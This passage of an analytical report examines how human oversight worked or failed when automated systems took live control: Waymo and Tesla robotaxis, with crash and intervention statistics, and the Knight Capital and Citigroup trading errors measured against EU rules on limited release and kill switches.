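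The same arrangement can work well when one car needs help, rather than hundreds as in San Francisco. During the response to a shooting in Austin, a Waymo blocked a street that emergency services needed. A police officer got into the front seat, spoke to Waymo's staff and drove the car into a nearby garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's account, the episode took less than three minutes. That is quick, but it still took up an officer's time during an emergency.

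### Explanations and fixes

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended its service as soon as the cars ran into trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

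The timeline largely supports this. Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, and then took almost another hour to suspend its service. Its representatives told the hearing that the delay occurred because Waymo's protocol was to let riders finish their trips and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The protocol explains why Waymo did not cancel trips already under way, but Waymo could have stopped accepting new ones.

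Still, the software was part of the problem. Engineers had designed the cars to wait for confirmation, and some waited in traffic lanes. Smith writes that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably shouldn't count as an automated vehicle that can manage without human help. The slow answers would have done much less harm if the cars had pulled over while they waited.

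Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. The company now gets an alert when cars' questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information, so they ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also started ranking urgent problems, given hotline staff more training and promised the city a line that stays open during large events.

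The alert is probably the most useful of these changes, because it could prompt an early suspension whatever caused the signals to go dark. Letting cars skip the check is sensible during power cuts, but it means that Waymo has dealt with an overloaded human check by dropping it, based on thousands of successful crossings. An earthquake or a flood would raise other questions, about rubble or water on the road, that could not be resolved with a map of the blackout. Mahmood therefore wanted Waymo to have staff it could call in during emergencies. Waymo would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity.

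The figure of 70 assistants also omits some of the people who did the work. Firefighters and police officers moved at least two of the cars, and Carroll complained that first responders had become a "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The company had trained 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles by December 2025, and it now says it has trained more than 35,000. The training is useful, but it makes public employees part of a private company's human backup, and they have the least time for that work during a disaster. Smith describes their work as a subsidy to the developers.

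California has since given emergency officials more power over the cars. Under rules announced in April 2026, they can send a company an electronic order to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules also set new standards for remote staff, the Sierra Daily News reports. An order to clear an area helps only if it arrives before the cars are stuck in a jam.

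### The earlier warning from Cruise

A smaller version of this problem had occurred in San Francisco more than two years earlier. In August 2023, soon after California approved paid driverless rides in the city, about ten cars belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stalled together in the North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars. City officials had already reported dozens of robotaxi standstills to the state before the approval.

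Cars stopped in 2023 because of a weak connection and in 2025 because the remote team was slow to answer. A driver stuck behind one couldn't tell the difference. A large blackout could cause both problems, since mobile networks need power too, and adding assistants wouldn't help cars that couldn't reach them.

Remote assistance is also too slow for some failures, however many people are on duty. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally the safe response after a collision, but dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse. The whole sequence took seconds. Cruise later lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

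A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit a schoolchild, who had minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services after the impact and then directed the car to the side of the road. The assistant had no part in the braking. Waymo told Markey that the software in the car handles all collision avoidance.

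### A wrong answer at a school bus

Waymo says its software can reject advice from remote assistants, as a safeguard against bad advice. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows the limits of that safeguard. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, though its findings are preliminary and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

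A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

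The software did what the law required until a person told it otherwise. In principle it could have rejected the answer, but it had asked because it was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. Bad advice about a path is easier for the car to catch than a wrong answer to a question of fact, because the sensors can show directly that a cyclist is in the way.

In his report, Markey asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or was looking at outdated video. The first is unlikely, because Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines and the NTSB places the assistant elsewhere. A slight video delay is also unconvincing, because the bus was standing still with its arms out. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant gave that answer. Cars were driving past the bus, which may have made it look as though traffic was free to pass.

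Remote staff were not the main cause of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year before Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025 to update the software, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January incident came a month after the recall.

### Waymo's crash record

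Waymo's crash record is nonetheless very good. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By November 2026 it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It told the March hearing that it had 88 percent fewer serious crashes in San Francisco.

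Waymo produced these figures itself, and a fair comparison with human drivers requires similar roads and the same method of counting crashes. But the gap is so wide that a moderate error in the comparison would not close it. The record also supports the basic design of remote assistance, in which the software handles split-second reactions and people help only with questions that can wait.

However, a crash rate does not include an ambulance stuck for 40 minutes. It is also averaged over millions of ordinary miles, so one bad evening in one city barely changes it. Someone deciding whether to allow more robotaxis in San Francisco would want to know how many minutes they block roads during emergencies, as well as how often they crash. Waymo publishes its crash figures but has declined to provide the figure for blocked roads.

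### Back to a driver on the freeway

Waymo tested its cars on freeways for years before it began offering public rides there in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By the autumn of 2026, it was offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

In May 2026 several Waymo cars drove into stretches of freeway that were closed for construction, and Waymo paused its freeway rides. A passenger quoted by Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, described feeling "utterly helpless" as the car drove through cones and away from the police. In June Waymo filed a federal recall report that listed more than a dozen such incidents. The company updated the software and began returning to freeways on 29 July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos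 are starting to run on freeways again*.

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It is unsurprising that three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, since they run the same software. Fleets in general call for caution for this reason, because a fault that would affect only one human driver can affect every car that reaches the same spot.

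California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones with people in them, despite the restrictions and fixes made after the May incidents. Waymo stopped paid freeway rides in all its other markets the same day. The company said the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

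ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo still offers rides on city streets and still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Freeway driving has therefore gone back from live AI control to the earlier stage, in which a person in the car can take over. Waymo could do this at once because it still employed people trained for it. To return to California's freeways without them, Waymo must show the state that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. The state has set no date for a decision.

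## Tesla's robotaxis in Austin: removing the safety monitor step by step

In November 2026 Waymo put people back behind the wheel for its freeway driving. Tesla had spent that year taking them out of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. It opened the service in June 2025 with a safety operator, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, in every car. By September 2026 it was carrying passengers in cars without a steering wheel. Tesla made this change in stages, but it has published so little about what the monitors did that outsiders cannot tell whether the cars were ready for each stage.

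### Who could stop the car

In October 2016, before the Austin trials, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that new Teslas would run the company's software in shadow mode, without controlling the car, while the owner drove. Tesla could then show regulators which crashes the software would have avoided or caused. Tesla has not published that comparison, but it does publish crash rates for customers who supervise the software while it drives. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) gives their rate as one crash per 6.36 million miles for the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per 963,000 miles for Tesla drivers without the software. The software was in control for the first figure and the owner could correct it, so these are not shadow-mode results.

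The Austin service began with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Accounts differ on where the monitor sat. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) mentions an observer in the front seat, while Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitor behind the wheel in two of the crashes. A monitor behind the wheel can brake and steer, but one in the passenger seat can use only the controls that Tesla has put within reach. In both crashes the car needed help and the monitor called a remote operator to drive it, which would be odd if the monitor was in the driver's seat and could have driven the car directly.

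These remote operators are the other part of Tesla's human backup. Unlike Waymo's, they may drive the car remotely, at up to 10 mph. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla did not give the senator a figure for its own delay.

Musk announced in December 2025 that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). A failure in these tests could not hurt a passenger, but it could still hurt cyclists and other drivers, and no monitor was in the car to intervene. The public began riding without a monitor on 22 January 2026, in what Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called "a few" of the cars. In those cars, only the software could react to a sudden hazard, since remote operators seem mainly to rescue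 cars that have already stopped.

Tesla started small services in Dallas and Houston in April. On 3 September it began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The same day the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the car as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. If a regulator told Tesla to put drivers back, as California in effect told Waymo, Tesla would first have to fit manual controls to the Cybercab.

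The Cybercab still could not use highways, and one rider's ten-minute trip took 70 minutes as a result, according to *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also still used human supervisors in some cars. By mid-November the regulator had records of eight Cybercab crashes. Four of them involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, in Austin and three other places, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

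### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin, all with a monitor aboard. Gioino estimates that the robotaxis had driven 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own safety report gives a human average of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so Gioino concludes that the robotaxis are four times worse than people. They would be more than eight times worse under an estimate attributed to NHTSA of one crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers.

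Fourteen crashes is a small count, so chance could have changed it a good deal. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given true average. There would be a 2.5 percent chance of 14 or more crashes if the true average were 7.65 per 800,000 miles, and the same chance of 14 or fewer if it were 23.5. The 95 percent interval for the true average therefore runs from 7.65 to 23.5 crashes per 800,000 miles, or from one crash per 105,000 miles to one per 34,000.

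Even the upper end of that range is well below 229,000 miles. If Tesla's cars averaged one crash every 229,000 miles, the chance of 14 or more crashes in 800,000 miles would be about 2 in 100,000, so bad luck does not explain the gap. But the two figures may not count the same things, and a confidence interval cannot show whether they do.

The sample is nearly useless for estimating the injury rate. Two of the crashes caused injuries, both minor and both in July 2025. The same calculation gives a range from one injury crash per 110,000 miles to one per 3.3 million.

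### Why the human comparison is shaky

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes, and defines a crash as any impact that causes or allegedly causes any property damage, injury or death. Companies may leave out some crashes with damage under $1,000, but not those in which their car was the only vehicle. Tesla therefore reported a car that touched a kerb at 2 mph while backing into a parking space, which few human drivers would report to anyone.

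Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, lists 17 crashes, with an average speed of 5.9 mph. Alvarez attributes eight to other road users, seven to Tesla's system and two to remote operators. In several of the eight, another driver ran into a stationary Tesla. Human drivers get hit at red lights too, so a comparison that excludes these eight crashes is fair only if it also excludes such crashes from the human average.

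The mileage is also uncertain. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. The 800,000 miles is an extrapolation from about 700,000 "paid miles" through November. If "paid miles" excludes driving between passengers, the cars drove more than 800,000 miles and crashed less often per mile. The difference could be large, since at least nine of the 17 crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Human averages also include highway driving, where a car can cover many miles without meeting a junction or a parked truck.

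Until May 2026, outsiders couldn't check the circumstances of the crashes either. The order lets companies claim that the written account of a crash is confidential, and Tesla was the only operator of self-driving cars to do so for every report. In February, Gioino called a collision with a fixed object at 17 mph perhaps the most damning. According to the account Tesla later released, uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, and the flat tyre touched a kerb as the car pulled over.

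Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most were not the system's fault, though by Alvarez's labels other people caused slightly under half. Secrecy had made Tesla look worse than it was. But Tesla wrote these accounts itself, and they are not always consistent. In a later report, from June 2026, the text describes an SUV reversing into a stopped Tesla, while the attached form lists the Tesla as backing up.

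### The crashes that monitors prevented

Even a perfect count of crashes and miles would not show how often monitors prevented a crash, which matters most when deciding whether to remove them. When a monitor stops a car just before it hits something, there is no crash to report. The 14 reported crashes are those that happened despite the monitors.

If the monitors prevented no crashes in those 800,000 miles, the software alone would have crashed 14 times, or once per 57,000 miles, and removing the monitors would not increase crashes. If they prevented 86, the software alone would have crashed 100 times, or once per 8,000 miles, and removing them would multiply crashes by about seven. Tesla would have filed the same 14 reports in both cases.

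The number of interventions would help narrow this down, but Tesla has not published it. It would still need interpretation, because a cautious monitor sometimes stops a car that would have stopped by itself. Tesla could replay each intervention in a simulator without the monitor's action and count the collisions, much as Volvo simulated the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Tesla may well have done this, and if so, the results would be far better evidence for its January decision than the crash reports are.

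### When the remote operator crashes

Remote operators caused some of the crashes. In July 2025 a car would not move forward, so the monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third case, from May, in which an operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while getting a car out of a dead-end street.

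By September there had been five crashes with a remote operator driving, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox contain no such case, though Waymo's could hardly contain one because it does not let its staff drive remotely.

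Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so the fact that all of them did, which Electrek also finds telling, doesn't show how often interventions fail. The five crashes could come from 50 interventions or 50,000, and Tesla refused to tell Markey how often its remote staff step in. The five crashes do show that remote intervention has risks of its own. A monitor in the car could at least see the fence, while a Cybercab's remote operator has only what the car transmits.

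### Crashes without a monitor

In July 2026 Elluswamy said that Tesla's cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts three crashes a month in cars without monitors from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. The early ones involved the tree stump, a metal chain across the entrance to a parking lot, and a truck that reversed into a Tesla, among others. Elluswamy's phrase fairly describes how bad these early crashes were, though not how many there were, and a later crash sent someone to hospital.

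According to Motorhead, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors by the end of September. The table shows the results of applying the earlier calculation to those figures.

| Cars | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2,000,000 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

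The intervals overlap, so the data do not show that either group crashed less often. They are evidence against the worst possibility, that monitors had been preventing most crashes, because the crash rate would then have jumped when the monitors were removed. But Tesla chose which cars lost their monitors and where those cars drove, and it had months to improve the software in between.

The 2 million mile figure is also doubtful. If Tesla's July figure was right, its cars drove the remaining 1.6 million miles in about ten weeks, which would take more than 100 cars each covering 200 miles a day. Electrek's figures for June add up to about 26 active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, found only eight active in Austin during a week in September. Tracking sites can miss cars, and the fleet may have grown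 elsewhere. If the true distance was 1 million miles, the crash rate would double to one per 42,000 miles.

The same doubt applies to Motorhead's claim that crashes grew faster than mileage. Motorhead's own numbers, combined with Tesla's July figure, imply that the crash rate fell, from one per 40,000 to 50,000 miles up to July to about one per 100,000 miles in August and September.

### The case for going slowly, and the reply

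Tesla told NHTSA that it plans to expand the Cybercab service gradually, and it has generally expanded its robotaxi service that way. It began with a dozen cars, withdrew the monitor from a few of them after seven months, and kept cars without monitors off faster roads. This approach limits the harm from mistakes. The crashes in the first nine months were mostly scrapes at parking speed, and none caused a serious injury. Uber, by contrast, cut from two operators to one across a whole fleet that drove at 44 mph at night.

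Critics reply that a slow rollout does not show the cars are ready. Dan O'Dowd, whose group The Dawn Project campaigns against Tesla's software, told Gioino that the company was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is". The released accounts do not support that claim. Electrek raises a better objection, asking how often these cars need a person to get them out of trouble and noting that the three-car fleet in Houston had the tree stump crash about a month after launch.

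The timing of the first rides without monitors is also hard to justify from public data. Of the seven collisions that Alvarez attributes to the system, four happened in December and January, just as Tesla was removing the monitors. They were minor, and four is too few to establish a trend. But a staged handover is a test only if the results of one stage determine whether the next goes ahead, and Tesla has not published what its cars had to achieve before it removed the monitors.

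The stages may also soon involve many more cars. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Texas had registered that many by late November 2026 and that riders had spotted 518 of them. Registered cars are not necessarily in service, but if most of these enter service, a power cut like San Francisco's could leave hundreds of Teslas waiting for help at once. Waymo's staff fell behind when they only had to answer questions, and a Tesla operator who has to drive a car out of a junction at walking pace will need longer for each one.

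## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the rules for limited release

Trading firms gave automated systems live control long before robotaxis carried passengers, and European law now requires them to set limits on each new algorithm before releasing it. Most of these algorithms follow rules that a programmer wrote and do not learn. A typical one splits a customer's large order into small ones and sends them to exchanges. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, reported in 2023 that firms trading with their own money did use machine learning, mainly to predict share and futures prices. Neither Knight Capital's failure in 2012 nor Citigroup's in 2022 involved machine learning.

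Both failures are still useful for judging trials of AI, because trading is a hard test for a human backup. A faulty trading program can make thousands of trades before anyone has read the first alert, whereas a robotaxi that can't interpret a situation can stop and wait for a person to answer.

### Testing without trading

Trading firms have two versions of shadow mode. In backtesting, a firm runs the algorithm on past prices and calculates what it would have earned. In paper trading, the algorithm receives live prices and decides what to buy and sell, but the firm records the trades instead of sending them to an exchange. Paper trading is closer to shadow mode, and it can reveal problems with late or missing data that a clean historical record doesn't contain.

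Neither method shows how the market reacts to the algorithm's own orders. Suppose a share is on sale at $10.00, and an algorithm predicts that it can be resold at $10.02 and orders 10,000. Under either method, the algorithm appears to buy them all at $10.00 and earn $200. In the real market, sellers might offer only 1,000 shares at $10.00, with another 2,000 at $10.01, 3,000 at $10.03 and 4,000 at $10.06. The purchase then costs $100,350, and reselling at $10.02 loses $150.

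A careful simulation can account for this if the firm has a record of every offer. The firm still has to guess how other traders would have reacted if they had noticed a large buyer, such as by raising their prices.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some tested algorithms on invented scenarios, some on past periods of market stress, and some on both. Firms then sent small pilot trades to the real market, examined them closely, and released the algorithm gradually. A pilot trade shows whether orders arrive and execute as intended. But an order for 100 shares barely moves the price, so it is weak evidence of how an order for 10,000 would affect it.

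### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 one of its programs bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake, and the firm lost about $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

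The program, called SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to start that day.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter made Power Peg stop once it had completed the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was complete. For the 2012 update, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg to switch on the new function. This was safe only if the new code had replaced the old on every server.

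Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers a day, but a technician missed the last of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to.

Installing the code in stages can have tested very little, because the exchange's scheme did not open until 1 August and presumably no orders carried the flag before then. All eight servers received their first flagged orders on the same morning, so the handover itself was not staged.

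At 8:01 am an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about a SMARS error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already completed. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. Paper trading could not have shown price moves like these, because Knight's own orders helped cause them.

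Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But the account they were watching collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but the monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also raised no alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

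Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders began to trigger it there too. Rolling back to an earlier version is a standard remedy for faulty software, and for faulty changes that AI agents make to live systems, but it helps only if the earlier version was safe.

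### Would more staff have helped?

Of the four jobs of recovery, Knight did worst at stopping the system. Its staff missed the emails but noticed the positions almost at once. However, they had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Taking over the system's work mattered much less, since the 212 small orders could presumably have waited or gone to another broker.

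Knight tried to repair the system before stopping it, and the repair went badly as a result. Most of the damage could not be undone because Knight had bought and sold real shares. It was left owning about $3.5 billion worth of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion worth of others.

One more person would have helped before the release, since the SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have caught the missed server. After the market opened, more technicians would probably have made little difference. They might have found the fault sooner, but they might also have tried more fixes like the rollback.

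A rehearsed procedure would have been more useful. If Knight's staff had practised disconnecting first and diagnosing afterwards, and had disconnected within five minutes, the firm might have lost about $50 million, assuming that losses built up evenly at the average of about $10 million a minute. An automatic stop would have been better still. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a control that blocked orders once the account passed its $2 million limit would have acted almost immediately. Bainbridge had recommended automatic responses for failures this fast.

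A firm has some reason to hesitate before disconnecting a trading system. Knight's SMARS handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it over a false alarm would have let down many customers. This is a good argument for deciding beforehand how large an unexplained position must be before someone disconnects the system.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a disaster drill to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, in a case the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on how brokers control their access to markets. It merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

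### The European rules on limited release

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the European Union. Several of the requirements closely match what Knight lacked, though the regulation would not have covered Knight's business in the United States.

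| Requirement | What the firm must do | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test environment | Test algorithms on systems kept apart from those that trade | Knight did not retest Power Peg after moving its counter |
| Review of changes | Have a designated person review any material change to live systems, and record who made and approved it | Nobody checked that all eight servers had the new code |
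| Controlled deployment | Set limits before release on the securities traded, the orders, the positions and the number of trading venues | Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| Limit on repetition | Switch a strategy off automatically after a preset number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on | Power Peg repeated its orders without limit |
| Kill switch | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS |
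| Real-time monitoring | Have both the trader in charge and an independent risk team watch, with alerts within five seconds | The monitoring screen raised no alerts |

Controlled deployment is the regulation's version of a staged handover. A firm might let a new algorithm trade five stocks on one exchange, with each order capped at $10,000 and the total position at $100,000. If the algorithm goes wrong, the firm ends up with at most $100,000 of unwanted shares, even if no one is watching. Tesla's gradual rollout limited harm in a similar way, but a single car can still kill someone. The regulation calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring even if the algorithm has worked well on another exchange.

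The limits have to apply to the right quantity. A cap on the total position would have stopped Power Peg, which sent millions of orders small enough to pass a cap on each order.

The kill switch cancels unfilled orders but can't reverse completed trades, and Knight had made 4 million trades by the time it stopped sending orders. The European Commission therefore also requires firms to have a continuity plan that covers shutting down an algorithm, dealing with the orders and positions it leaves behind, and training staff in the procedure. The plan must allow for staff being unavailable, and firms must test it every year.

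The staffing rules are much vaguer than the technical ones. A firm must employ "a sufficient number" of people who understand its algorithms. It must also keep their skills up to date and give its risk staff enough authority to challenge traders. The regulation sets no minimum number of people per algorithm and no required hours of practice, unlike the rule for US nuclear operators. A single ratio would make little sense because firms differ so much in size, but the wording leaves each firm to judge how small a team is sufficient.

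### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the United Kingdom, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The error tested preset limits and human monitoring in ordinary use; the firm was not trying out a new system, and the algorithm that handled the order worked as intended. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the order.

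The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600. The trader checked the total in a field that should have multiplied units by price, but a data feed was down and the software used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the right amount.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, which a trader can override, and some came from hard blocks, which cancel an order whatever the trader does. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with a click. A second window showed that the remaining order was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

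| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part of it after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after trading began, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares outside the United Kingdom fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

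More than 99 percent of the mistaken order never traded, but the $1.4 billion that did was still 24 times what the trader meant to sell. The controls helped limit the sales, and so did the algorithm's normal way of working. It was spreading the sales over the rest of the day to avoid moving prices, which gave the trader time to find the mistake. An algorithm designed to sell immediately could have done far more damage in 14 minutes.

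The firm had no hard block in London on the total value of an order, although its New York desk had used one since 2013, at that time set at $4 billion. The FCA found that such a block would have cancelled the entire order. London did have a $2 billion hard block on each stock within an order, which the firm cut to $250 million three days after the mistake.

Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it again until after the mistake. Limits on an algorithm can thus weaken over time, as a team of people can, if nobody checks that temporary changes are reversed.

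### Who was watching on the public holiday

The team that normally monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders was on planned leave. At 8:48 am, eight minutes before the order went through, it handed over to a desk whose usual job was to look after outside clients' trades. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), one member of that desk was responsible for the monitoring screen. (The authority supervises the financial soundness of British banks and large investment firms.)

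Within six seconds of the order arriving, the screen displayed 284 alerts about unusually large orders, visibly linked to a single trader. The person covering the screen did not pass them on. Meanwhile, staff on the desk were answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other trading desks and checking the news to find the cause. The people who were supposed to notice Citigroup's order were busy dealing with its effects, much as Waymo's hotline was slowest when the most cars were stuck.

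A second monitoring team also missed the mistake, because its software filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts. The team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking that a junior colleague had recorded another trade correctly. The firm's position was $800 million in the wrong direction and growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30.

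The usual team might well have done better, but neither regulator established that it would have. It knew the screen, the alerts pointed to one person, and a phone call at 8:58 would have prevented about 12 minutes of selling. A hard block on the order's total value would have worked even on a public holiday with nobody at the screen, so adding one was the more important fix. The firm did so 11 days later.

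Citigroup had received warnings as well. In May 2018 its staff missed an alert that an exchange had rejected one half of a paired trade, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software listed alerts without ranking them by size. The Prudential Regulation Authority also gave the firm repeated feedback about its trading controls between 2018 and 2022. The authority criticized the firm for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them. A test of the whole path might have shown what would happen when one program was missing a price feed and the confirmation window was easy to click through.

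The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm £33.88 million and the FCA fined it about £27.77 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. Together the fines were larger than the firm's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3 percent of its loss.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

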